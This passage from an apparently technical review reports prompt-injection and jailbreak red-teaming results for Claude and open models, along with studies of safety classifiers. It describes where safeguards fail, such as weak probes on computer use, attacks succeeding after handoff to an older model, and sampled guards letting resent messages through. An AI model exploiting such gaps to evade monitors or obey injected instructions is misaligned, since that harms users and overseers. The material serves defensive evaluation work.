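| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% → 0% | 91% → 50% | 75.9 → 70.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% → 33% | 100% → 96% | 69.6 → 66.9 |

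ACT's results against jailbreaks are strong, especially since the attacker could adapt. On Qwen3-8B, 30% of jailbreaks succeeded after training on full outputs, compared with none for ACT. ACT was less effective against injections. It failed almost completely on Gemma, and even on gpt-oss-20b the attacker succeeded in more than a third of cases. The injections only tried to make a model begin its answer with a particular word, in a single exchange without tools, so the results are little evidence of how ACT would work for agents.

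ACT lowered the models' MMLU scores by about three to eight points. For gpt-oss-20b, training on outputs was a better choice because it stopped jailbreaks equally well and lowered the score by only about two points. The version of gpt-oss-20b trained against injections also became less accurate on ordinary tasks with clean data, dropping from 88.8% to 72.1%, although Qwen3-8B lost less than a point. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

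Shah and colleagues also tested whether the defence would hold if they replaced each defended model's reasoning with reasoning that had led the undefended model to comply with a jailbreak. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the models trained on outputs lost their robustness. When Qwen3-8B was allowed to continue the compliant reasoning, it did so for an average of 342 tokens before correcting itself, and it refused in 95% of cases.

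ACT evidently makes a model's verdict depend less on its reasoning. Some guard models may likewise settle on a verdict before they write a rationale. The drawback is that good reasoning may also lose influence, for instance when a model can detect only through reasoning that a request is harmful, or that an alarming one is innocent. The experiments did not cover such cases.

It is also unclear whether ACT would stop Chain-of-Thought Hijacking. The jailbreaks in the tests were reworded requests, and the substituted reasoning was about the request itself. If the refusal dilution explanation is correct, a strong refusal signal at the start could still fade over tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning about a puzzle.

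## Claude models tested against prompt injection with thinking on and off

The evidence for large commercial models is cruder than the internal measurements from small open ones. Testers run the same attacks with thinking on and off and compare how many succeed. Most published comparisons come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents the company releases with its models. Both settings use the same weights, so these tests avoid the main problem with comparing o1 and GPT-4o, which differed in much more than their reasoning.

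Four cards from 2026 cover seven Claude models with thinking on and off. Some results show better resistance to prompt injection with thinking on, and others show better resistance with it off. The latest card corrects some of the earlier results.

### How the tests work

The Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, and the UK AI Security Institute. Thousands of people had attacked leading models in Gray Swan's online arena, and the company selected attacks that worked on several models. It replays these against an agent in 19 scenarios. The attacks try to extract confidential data, give the agent a competing goal, or make it produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action, such as an unauthorised payment. Gray Swan reports the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Gray Swan does not show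 Anthropic the scenarios or the models' responses, so Anthropic can't train on them but also can't investigate a surprising result.

Because Claude models eventually resisted nearly every attack in ART, Anthropic announced a replacement in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5. The new benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), adds coding and computer use to ART's tool use. Like ART's, its attacks come from public competitions, and they aim at irreversible harm such as deleting data or sending it to an outsider. The first version had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and a later one had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. According to the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker given 15 attempts in the later version had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Anthropic's newest model at the time and a 9.2% chance against the best model from another company. Every model in the IPI results had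 its thinking on, so the benchmark can't show what thinking contributes.

The most useful comparisons come from Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan built using search, reinforcement learning and the insights of human testers. Shade makes 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. In the computer-use scenarios, the agent works through a graphical interface. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new ones. For the computer-use test, Gray Swan optimises the attacks directly on the test scenarios.

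Anthropic runs the browser test itself. The version in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card has 389 scenarios and an adaptive attacker with ten attempts at each. The Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 cards use 129 scenarios with attacks by professional red-teamers, and the Fable 5.1 card uses 110, again with ten attempts at each. In every version, a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.

### Results in both settings

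The table below gives success rates with thinking on, then off, for models without additional safeguards. The figures for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 come from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, those for Sonnet 4.6 from the Sonnet 5 card, and those for Opus 4.8 from the Opus 5 card. The two settings in each row are the most useful comparison because the tests changed between cards.

| Test | Model | Successful attempts (on / off) | Scenarios with a success (on / off) |
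|---|---|---|---|
| ART, 100 attempts | Opus 4.6 | – | 21.7% / 14.8% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.3% / 31.6% | 70.0% / 87.5% |
| Coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% / 0.7% | 10.0% / 17.5% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Coding | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.71% / 45.26% | 90% / 100% |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% / 17.44% | 57.5% / 95% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% / 19.0% | 92.9% / 92.9% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% / 35.4% | 78.6% / 85.7% |
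| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% / 20.0% | 78.6% / 85.7% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% / 14.4% | 42.9% / 64.3% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% / 6.21% | 50.0% / 64.3% |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% / 16.23% | 54.2% / 49.4% |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | 6.40% / 5.06% | 18.8% / 16.2% |
| Browser | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% / 0.49% | 2.1% / 2.8% |
| Browser | Sonnet 4.6 | 50.7% / 47.3% | 76.0% / 76.7% |
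| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% / 17.8% | 62.8% / 46.5% |

In coding, thinking reduced the attack success rate for every model that Shade attacked successfully at least once. In the browser, it raised the per-attempt success rate for four of the five models. Those four had been more robust with thinking in coding, so the effect of thinking on a given model differed between the two settings.

In the computer-use tests, attacks on Sonnet 4.5 succeeded more than twice as often with thinking on, but Shade broke 13 of the 14 scenarios within 200 attempts in both settings. For Opus 4.8, thinking slightly raised the share of attempts that succeeded but reduced the number of scenarios broken from nine to seven, so whether it helped depends on which measure matters to the operator.

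Anthropic discusses only the ART result as a reversal. In the Opus 4.6 card, it writes that thinking had made previous Claude models more robust. It adds that this reversal did not appear in Opus 4.6's other tests and that it has no evidence of a systematic decline in safety. The statement about previous models may refer only to ART, because the same card shows that thinking made Sonnet 4.5 less robust on computer use and both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 less robust in the browser.

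The ART reversal is also small in absolute terms. If the reported chance is an average over the 19 scenarios, 21.7% is about 4.1 scenarios and 14.8% is about 2.8. A single scenario vulnerable only with thinking on would account for most of the difference.

### Is the browser difference real?

Opus 4.8's browser result is a large reversal on a test with enough scenarios for a meaningful calculation. The attacker succeeded at least once in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking on and in 60 with it off. A standard test divides the difference between the two shares by the variation that chance alone would be expected to produce:

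$$z = \frac{p_{\text{on}} - p_{\text{off}}}{\sqrt{2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)/n}} = \frac{0.628 - 0.465}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.547 \times 0.453 / 129}} \approx 2.6,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the two shares and $n$ is the number of scenarios. If thinking made no difference, a $z$ this far from zero would turn up in slightly less than 1% of comparisons.

This formula treats the two sets of scenarios as independent samples, but they are the same 129 scenarios tested twice. A paired test would be right. It ignores the scenarios with the same outcome in both settings and compares $b$, the number broken only with thinking on, with $c$, the number broken only with it off:

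$$z_{\text{paired}} = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}.$$

Anthropic has not published $b$ and $c$, but the totals imply that their difference is 21 and their sum is between 21 and 117. The paired $z$ is therefore between 1.9 and 4.6. It would be above 2.6 if the same scenarios tended to be weak in both settings, which is likely.

Counting attempts instead of scenarios would greatly exaggerate the evidence. The attacker made 1,290 attempts in each setting, and treating these as independent gives a $z$ of about 8. But if each attempt had an independent 31.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

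$$1 - (1 - 0.315)^{10} \approx 98\%,$$

whereas the attacker broke only 63% of the scenarios with thinking on. With thinking off, the formula predicts 86%, and the actual figure was 47%. Successes were concentrated in the weaker scenarios, at an average of about five out of ten attempts in each broken scenario with thinking on and about four with it off. Repeating an attack on a scenario that has already failed reveals little about how the model would handle a different one.

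A striking row in a long table can also arise by chance. If thinking made no difference in any of 16 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one result as extreme as a $z$ of 2.6 would be about one in eight. The best-supported difference in the table is Opus 4.8's coding result, where thinking helped. Shade broke 38 of the 40 scenarios with thinking off and 23 with it on, which gives a paired $z$ of at least 3.4 however the two sets of broken scenarios overlap.

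### The labelling error

The first results for the Claude 5 models suggested that turning thinking on or off no longer mattered much. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reported that 0.56% of coding attacks on the model succeeded with thinking and 0.41% without it. The rates for computer use were 0.54% and 0.39%.

Gray Swan later found that the runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking on. Anthropic had changed the API default for its newer models, so requests that didn't mention thinking now used adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to think. The tests had left the setting out, so they compared one form of thinking with another. Anthropic explains the error in the Fable 5.1 card and gives results with the correct settings.

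| Test | Model | First published (on / "off") | Fable 5.1 card (on / off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.41% | 2.68% / 3.61% |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.29% | 0.3% / 0.15% |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% / 0.39% | 0.18% / 3.57% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% / 6.04% | 2.25% / 4.86% |

The correction applies to the Shade results labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models, in both coding and computer use. In the earlier cards, these are the figures for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. Their results with thinking on had the right label, as did both sets of results for Opus 4.8 and older models, so the error does not affect the earlier table.

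In the corrected computer-use figures, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 20 times as often with thinking off as with it on (100 times in 2,800 attempts, compared with five). But those successes came from only four of the 14 scenarios with thinking off and one with it on, and a difference of three scenarios could easily be due to chance.

Opus 5's coding results are harder to interpret because the new test also includes responses from the older Opus 4.8. When a classifier detects possible cybersecurity misuse in a request to one of the newer Claude models, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. The earlier tests measured the model alone. Opus 4.8 gave 57% of the valid responses in Opus 5's new coding test, which probably explains why the success rate with thinking on rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, even though that setting was already correct in the earlier test. The 2.68% and 3.61% rates describe a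 mixture of two models, so they are weak evidence about thinking in Opus 5 itself.

Sonnet 5 gives a cleaner comparison, because it answered every coding request itself. About 24 of 8,000 attacks succeeded with thinking on (0.3%), across seven scenarios, compared with about 12 of 8,000 with thinking off (0.15%), across four. When Anthropic added a safeguard to the runs with thinking off, the success rate rose to 0.20% and the number of broken scenarios to seven. This increase was probably due to chance variation between runs rather than the safeguard helping the attacker, and it was about as large as the difference between thinking on and off.

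It is also unclear whether thinking was actually off in the browser test. Anthropic ran that test in Claude Cowork, its product for office tasks, and the Opus 5 card gives results "without thinking" for three models, including Opus 4.8. But in the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that thinking cannot be disabled in Cowork, and it reports browser results only with thinking on. Cowork may have changed between the two cards, or the earlier test may have had a way around the restriction. The correction does not mention the browser test. Opus 5 had nearly the same results in both browser settings (3.70% and 4.30%), as did Sonnet 5 (0.93% and 1.01%). This could be because thinking was on in both settings or because it made no difference. Opus 4.8's two runs evidently differed in some way, and until Anthropic explains how, the browser reversal is less certain than the calculation suggests.

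### Why the direction changes

Attacks tailored to one setting could produce much of this pattern. If Shade was trained to attack coding agents with thinking off, the results would overstate how much thinking protects them. Anthropic has not published which setting it used to train Shade. It does warn that attacks on Sonnet 4.6 should succeed unusually often because Sonnet 4.6 was one of the models used in that training. Sonnet 4.6 also shows the widest gap between settings in the coding test.

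The opposite bias may affect the browser test. For the version in the Fable 5.1 card, the red-teamers developed their attacks against Opus 4.7. If they did so in Cowork, the model was probably thinking, and their attacks would suit that setting. Opus 4.8, the next version of the same model, would then be particularly vulnerable with thinking on. This is a conjecture, but Anthropic accepts that models do worse against attacks made for them, and for that reason it no longer reports IPI results for models that competitors had targeted.

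The apparent benefit of thinking also depended on the attacker. On computer use, an early version of Shade broke four of the 14 scenarios for Opus 4.5 and one for Opus 4.6 with thinking off, but none for either model with thinking on. Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger attacker. Against this one, thinking reduced the share of attempts that succeeded only from 35.4% to 28.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 20.0% to 17.8% for Opus 4.6, as the first table shows.

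In coding, too, the effect of thinking on the Claude 5 models reversed when only the attacker changed. Against the older Shade, thinking had seemed to help Opus 5 and slightly harm Sonnet 5. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, using the same 40 scenarios. With thinking on, the new version's attacks succeeded more often against Opus 5 (90.93%, compared with 84.94% with thinking off) and much less often against Sonnet 5 (19.47%, compared with 40.30%). The older results were weak, and substitutions by Opus 4.8 complicate those for Opus 5, but nobody could have predicted the new results from the old ones.

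The form in which the injection reaches the model may also matter. In coding, it usually arrives as text, which the model can compare with what the user asked for, while in browser and computer use the model may see it in a screenshot. McDonald and colleagues found that reasoning added little robustness to images until the image-processing part of the model was hardened, which could explain why thinking helped the older Claude models less on browser and computer tasks. But the corrected results don't fit this explanation well, since the Claude 5 models gained more from thinking on computer use than in coding against the older Shade.

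Training must account for part of the variation, because models differ under the same test conditions. In computer-use tests with the same attacker and scenarios, thinking more than doubled the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 but somewhat reduced it for Opus 4.5. As a model learns to reason, it may also learn to recognise injections, or it may mainly get better at completing whatever task it finds. The agent hijacking research described earlier concluded that the second happened with Qwen-Flash. Anthropic has not published enough about its training to show which happened in each Claude model.

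Chance could explain several of the smaller differences. On the older browser test, for instance, Sonnet 4.5's scenario rates of 54.2% and 49.4% give a $z$ of about 1.4, even with 389 scenarios. Chance can't plausibly explain Opus 4.8's coding result, and it probably doesn't explain the large gap in Sonnet 5's results against the new Shade. In both cases, thinking reduced the success rate. Tailored attacks could still explain either result.

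A better test would train a separate attacker against each setting, with the same number of attempts, and then try both sets of attacks on both settings. If each set worked best on the setting it was made for, tailoring would be the cause. If thinking still lowered the success of attacks made to defeat it, the protection would be real. The test would also need many more than 14 scenarios, and it would need to report each scenario's results in both settings so readers could run a paired test.

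Other companies' publications don't support a comparison like the one for Opus 4.8. When VentureBeat compared what developers had disclosed about Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, OpenAI had published scores on prompt injection benchmarks, but no success rates for each kind of agent task and no figures for repeated attempts. Google had described improvements over its previous models, but had not published absolute rates by task or results for repeated attempts.

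New comparisons of Claude with thinking on and off may also become rare. The Fable 5.1 card has no results with thinking off because developers can't disable it. The same applies to Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). With these models, developers can instead choose how much thinking to use and which safeguards to add.

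### What the safeguards add

Anthropic runs prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect the result of each tool call, such as the text of a web page, before the model acts on it, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows how the probes changed the share of successful Shade attempts in each setting. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from the Opus 5 card and the rest from the Fable 5.1 card.

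| Test | Model | Thinking on, without → with probes | Thinking off, without → with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 17.44% → 4.11% |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 2.68% → 0.39% | 3.61% → 0.42% |
| Coding, new Shade | Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 84.94% → 17.00% |
| Coding, new Shade | Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 40.30% → 37.51% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 6.21% → 3.75% |
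| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.18% → 0.18% | 3.57% → 3.29% |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4.86% → 1.04% |

In coding, the probes stopped 70% to 88% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, with similar results whether thinking was on or off. For Opus 4.8, they also narrowed the gap between the two settings from about ten percentage points to two. On this evidence, adding probes helps an operator more than choosing the right thinking setting, at least for coding with these models.

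The probes were much less effective elsewhere. They stopped only 28% of the computer-use attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8 with thinking on, and 40% with it off. They made little difference to Sonnet 5 against the new version of Shade in either setting. With probes on, the new Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5, with thinking on or off, even though more than four-fifths of its attempts failed.

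Auto mode adds a second layer. It combines the probes with a classifier that can block an agent's actions, the permission check from Claude Code that cannot see the agent's reasoning. The probes examine what comes in and the classifier examines what the agent is about to do, so a successful attack has to get past both. On the browser test with 129 scenarios, Anthropic compared models that had neither layer with models in auto mode:

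| Model | Thinking on, no safeguards → auto mode | Thinking off, no safeguards → auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% → 0.08% | 17.8% → 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% → 0% | 4.30% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% → 0% | 1.01% → 0% |

Auto mode removed the large difference between Opus 4.8's two runs, whatever its cause, and one attempt in 1,290 succeeded in each setting. Anthropic does not give browser results with the probes alone, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the classifier.

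Some attacks could still succeed against auto mode despite the result of zero. If a fraction $p$ of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, the chance of finding none in 129 would be $(1-p)^{129}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 2.3%. The test is therefore compatible with auto mode failing in up to about one scenario in 43. The red-teamers had also developed the attacks against a model rather than against auto mode, and Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can do much worse once attackers adapt to it.

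Anthropic accepted slightly weaker protection in its browser safeguards to reduce false alarms, which can interrupt legitimate work. According to the Opus 4.6 card, the updated safeguards raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms in real use as the earlier set. With thinking off, the share of attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.6 rose from 0.03% with the earlier safeguards to 0.08% with the updated ones. For Opus 4.5, it rose from 0.21% to 0.40%.

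Safeguards can also interfere with each other. In the older coding test of Fable 5.1, the misuse classifier passed so many requests to the older Opus 4.8 that Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. Attacks succeeded against 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 answered and none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. In the browser test without safeguards, Opus 4.8 took over in only 11% of attempts, but 20 of the 29 successful attacks were against it. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact. Auto mode stopped all the browser attacks on Fable 5.1, but one succeeded against the earlier Fable 5 after a classifier had handed the session to Opus 4.8.

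## Safety classifiers trained with and without a written rationale

Anthropic's tests show that separate classifiers can add a lot to an agent's own resistance to prompt injection, but they don't show whether a classifier should reason before it decides. Small open guard models are better for studying that question because researchers can train the same model twice on the same examples, once with the rationales and once without.

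### The case for rationales

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *GuardReasoner* that guard models performed poorly because developers had trained them only to output labels. Their guard model, also called GuardReasoner, judges whether a user's prompt is harmful, whether a model's reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

The researchers took four existing collections of labelled conversations as training data. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each example with its correct labels and had it write a rationale, in steps, that led to those labels. This produced about 127,000 examples with an average of 3.6 steps each. The researchers then trained Llama models of three sizes to write the rationale followed by the labels. In a second stage, they sampled several outputs per example and selected the examples that the model got right only some of the time. They trained the model to prefer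 the correct outputs on these examples, with extra weight on those it usually got wrong.

Guard researchers usually report an F1 score, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged cases that really are harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, the largest GuardReasoner averaged 84.1 over 13 benchmarks. GPT-4o scored 78.6 with a prompt to think step by step, and Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard from Meta built on the same Llama model, scored 63.3. Llama Guard 3 had different training data, though, so its low score says little about rationales. Liu and colleagues also trained label-only guards of their own, which make a closer comparison:

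| Model size | Labels only, one collection | Labels only, all four collections | Rationales, first stage | Rationales, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 74.3 | 74.7 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| 3B | 73.6 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| 8B | 78.9 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 84.0 |

Rationales seem to add between 6 and 16 points over label-only guards trained on the same four collections. But the 8B label-only guard did much worse when trained on four collections than on one, mainly because its F1 for recognising refusals fell from 88 to 57. A lack of rationales can't explain that drop, because neither version had any. Something about the labels or format of the added data probably hurt the label-only guards and made the rationales look more valuable than they were.

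Rationales also let people check a guard's decisions. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label and asked three annotators to relabel them with the guard's explanation in view. With the corrected labels, the 8B guard's F1 on harmful prompts rose from 81.1 to 89.9. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the annotators re-examined only the guard's apparent errors, and its explanations could have swayed them.

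### The same model with and without rationales

Na used the GuardReasoner data for the matched classifiers mentioned earlier, which differ only in whether they learned to write a rationale. The scores are averages over three training runs.

| Base model | With rationales | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | – | 82.90 |

On the Llama model, the rationales made no measurable difference. Na's score with rationales is close to the 81.0 that Liu and colleagues reported for the first stage of training on the same base model, but Na's label-only guard scored nearly seven points higher than theirs. This supports the suspicion that the original label-only guards were poor.

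T5-base, a small model of an older design, did seven points better without rationales. Na suggests this is because a model always continues from correct text in training but from its own output in use, so an early mistake in a long rationale can make the verdict wrong. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence, which seems right for such a small model.

ModernBERT is an encoder, a model that reads the whole input at once and outputs scores instead of text. Na's ModernBERT-based guard, LeanGuard, has 395 million parameters, about a third as many as the Llama model, and slightly outscored the published 1B and 3B versions of GuardReasoner (82.05 and 82.50). It reached 81.4 with a quarter of the training examples. ModernBERT also had newer general training, so Na claims only that a small classifier is good enough for these benchmarks, not that encoders are better.

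Three runs per version are too few to rule out a small benefit from rationales. Scores varied by up to 0.4 points (one standard deviation) between runs, so a real difference of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed. *Safety Through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025) did report a small benefit. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on one of the four collections, reached an F1 of 84.1 with rationales from DeepSeek-R1 and 83.2 without. It also reached 84.1 with single-sentence rationales of about 15 tokens instead of 300. Together, the matched experiments suggest that rationales add at most about one point on standard benchmarks.

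### Whether the verdict comes before the rationale

Na attributes the missing benefit to the guard choosing a label first and then writing a justification. The training data encourage this because GPT-4o was given the correct label before it wrote each rationale, and it wrote the rationale to support that label. A guard that learns to imitate these rationales isn't given the label, so it has to choose one early.

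To test this, Na had the guard write several rationales for each input and took a majority vote of the verdicts. The final verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a linear probe to read the verdict from the guard's internal state as it answered, then applied the probe to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 near the beginning of the rationale and 0.67 at the end.

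The resampling result is weaker evidence than it looks. Let $\hat y_0$ be the verdict the guard would give with no rationale and $\hat y$ the verdict it gives after writing one. Na's argument requires that

$$\Pr[\hat y \neq \hat y_0]$$

is small, because a rationale that rarely changes the verdict can rarely correct a mistake. But resampling compares the verdicts after different rationales with each other, and never with $\hat y_0$. If a guard's first impression of a message were wrong and every rationale corrected it, the verdicts would all agree and resampling would show no change at all. A direct test would force the guard to answer without a rationale and compare the two verdicts.

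In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with an ordinary Llama-8B model. Without reasoning, the model labelled 1,095 safe texts as unsafe. With reasoning, it corrected 705 of these but mislabelled 63 safe texts that it had labelled correctly without reasoning. Reasoning therefore does more than justify a first impression in that model. The model had not been trained on rationales that argue for a known label, which may be why it behaved differently from Na's guard.

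The probe is better evidence that Na's guard contains some information about the verdict early on. Still, an average of 0.67 at both points could hide changes in opposite directions, and a probe for harm may partly detect an alarming topic rather than harm itself. The refusal probe of Yin and colleagues has the same problem. Whatever the mechanism, the matched F1 scores show that the rationale did little to improve accuracy on these benchmarks.

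A rationale also makes the verdict partly random when the guard samples its text. If 5% of inputs can receive either verdict, a user whose harmful message is among them may get it through by sending it again unchanged. A label-only guard gives the same message the same score every time. Operators could remove the randomness from a guard that writes rationales by making it always choose its most likely next token.

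### Recall when false alarms must be rare

F1 is a poor guide to how a guard performs in real use, because precision depends on how common harmful messages are. The hypothetical check in the first section, which caught 90 of 100 harmful actions and blocked 1% of 9,900 harmless ones, has an F1 of 62. Its F1 would be 94 with the same error rates on a benchmark of 100 harmful and 100 harmless cases.

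Operators therefore start from the false-positive rate they can tolerate. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the score a guard gives to a message $x$, with higher scores meaning more likely harm. For a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the operator chooses the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ so that

$$\Pr[\sigma(x) > \tau_\alpha \mid x \text{ harmless}] = \alpha,$$

and then measures recall at that threshold:

$$\text{recall at } \alpha = \Pr[\sigma(x) > \tau_\alpha \mid x \text{ harmful}].$$

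For a guard that writes text, the score is the probability it gives to the word for "harmful" when it reaches its verdict.

With $\alpha$ at 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages and the reasoning guard only 10.1%, even though their F1 scores were within a point of each other. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and the rates from the benchmarks carry over:

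| | LeanGuard | Reasoning guard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 45 | 10 |
| Harmful requests missed | 55 | 90 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Flagged requests that are harmful | about 1 in 224 | about 1 in 991 |

LeanGuard is clearly better, but neither guard is accurate enough at this threshold to block requests on its own. Nearly all the people either guard stopped would have done nothing wrong, and more than half of the harmful requests would still get through. Keeping false alarms to a tolerable number would require a false-positive rate far below 1%, where recall is even lower.

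The two guards also differ in architecture, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the rationale. LeanGuard is an encoder with a separate output for each label, trained only to classify, while the reasoning guard is a text generator. The label-only Llama guard would have been the matched comparison, but Na does not report its recall at 1%.

### One guard with thinking on and off

Chegini and colleagues at Apple come closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They tested ordinary language models, reasoning models, and models trained specifically as classifiers. For safety detection, the models judged prompts and replies from the benchmarks Liu and colleagues used. For hallucination detection, they judged whether a reference document supported an answer. The ordinary and reasoning models did both tasks, and each specialised classifier did only one.

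Their safety guard was a Llama-3-8B model trained on the GuardReasoner data. They describe only one training run, on examples with rationales, so the results with thinking off apparently come from the same guard made to answer immediately. The comparison therefore tests the effect of switching reasoning off, not of training on labels alone. The table lists safety detection results with thinking on, then off.

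| Model | Accuracy | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 3% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B safety guard | 80.6% / 76.9% | 13.8% / 40.0% | 32.2% / 54.8% | 46.0% / 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% / 80.4% | 8.1% / 31.7% | 27.3% / 52.2% | 40.2% / 59.1% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% / 81.7% | 16.1% / 39.8% | 37.7% / 55.4% | 49.6% / 62.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 80.2% / 81.9% | 22.3% / 39.9% | 43.4% / 55.5% | 54.9% / 63.4% |
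| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8% / 80.5% | 24.1% / 36.1% | 44.9% / 54.4% | 57.8% / 62.5% |

With thinking off, the safety guard caught nearly three times as many harmful texts at the strictest of these thresholds. At all three thresholds, every model in the table did better with thinking off, although the gap narrowed as the researchers allowed more false alarms. The gap for the safety guard is close to the one Na found between LeanGuard and the reasoning guard, so the difference in architecture was probably not the main cause of Na's result.

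Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. After reasoning, the safety guard gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many that it got wrong. In one case, an ordinary Llama-8B model raised its estimate of the chance that a safe text was unsafe from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. The average score across many false positives also rose steadily during reasoning. Part of that rise is inevitable, because the researchers selected texts that the model ended up calling unsafe.

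Recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how a guard ranks the texts, so pushing all the scores towards 0 and 1 would not change it if their order stayed the same. Recall falls when harmless texts get some of the very highest scores. With thinking on, the safety guard wrongly flagged 15% of harmless texts at the default threshold of 0.5. To bring that down to 1%, an operator has to raise the threshold until it excludes nearly all of those high-scoring mistakes, which also excludes most of the correct detections. On XSTest, a benchmark of 446 replies, a 1% limit allows at most four false alarms. At that limit, the safety guard's recall was 78% with thinking off and zero with thinking on.

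The small gains in accuracy from thinking are also less impressive than they seem, because accuracy is measured at the default threshold, which an operator can change. A measure that covers all thresholds is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the safety guard, this was 88.4% with thinking off and 85.5% with it on, so the guard was better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones without reasoning, but its default threshold was poorly set. An operator who set the threshold properly might gain nothing from the rationale, even in accuracy.

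The results for hallucination detection are more mixed. QwQ-32B's average recall at 1% was again higher without thinking (51.8% against 39.2%), but at 5% it was slightly higher with thinking (69.1% against 65.6%). On questions about COVID-19 research, thinking raised recall at 1% from 26.6% to 70.6%. Checking an answer against a document involves several steps, which may be why reasoning helps more there than in deciding whether a message is harmful.

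The researchers tried to combine the benefits of both modes by averaging their scores. This worked well for hallucination detection with QwQ-32B, where it raised recall on the COVID-19 questions to 79.2%. It helped much less in safety detection. Among five ordinary language models, the average beat the better mode's recall at 1% in three cases, by no more than 1.3 percentage points, and fell short by 1.7 and 3.1 points in the other two. Averaging also requires running both modes on every message, whereas deployed cascades run the slower check on a message only when a fast one flags it.

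Telling the models to be cautious also helped only partly. Instructing QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only when at least 90% certain raised its recall at 1% on a set of real user messages from 21.5% to 40.1% with thinking on. Turning thinking off still gave better results overall. Asking QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number worked worse than reading its token probabilities. Its average recall at 1% was then only 15.5% with thinking and 10.0% without. Models tend to repeat a few numbers, so many texts get the same score and no threshold can separate them.

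### Policies the guard has not seen

Na expects rationales to help where a decision takes several steps, such as applying a policy with many conditions. The standard benchmarks mostly test whether a classifier can recognize texts that are harmful in a general sense. A single number computed from LeanGuard's internal state already separates those texts from harmless ones quite well, so a rationale can add little.

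Sreedhar and colleagues tested harder cases by giving each guard a new policy with the text it had to judge. Some policies forbade financial or tax advice. Others allowed things that a guard normally flags, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. Overall, the guard trained on rationales scored an F1 of 87.8, and the guard trained only on labels scored 84.5. Nearly all of the difference came from the benchmark whose policies could contradict the guards' training, where the rationale-trained guard scored 88.2 and the label-only guard 81.8. The scores were 87.6 and 87.1 on the other benchmark, which overlapped more with that training.

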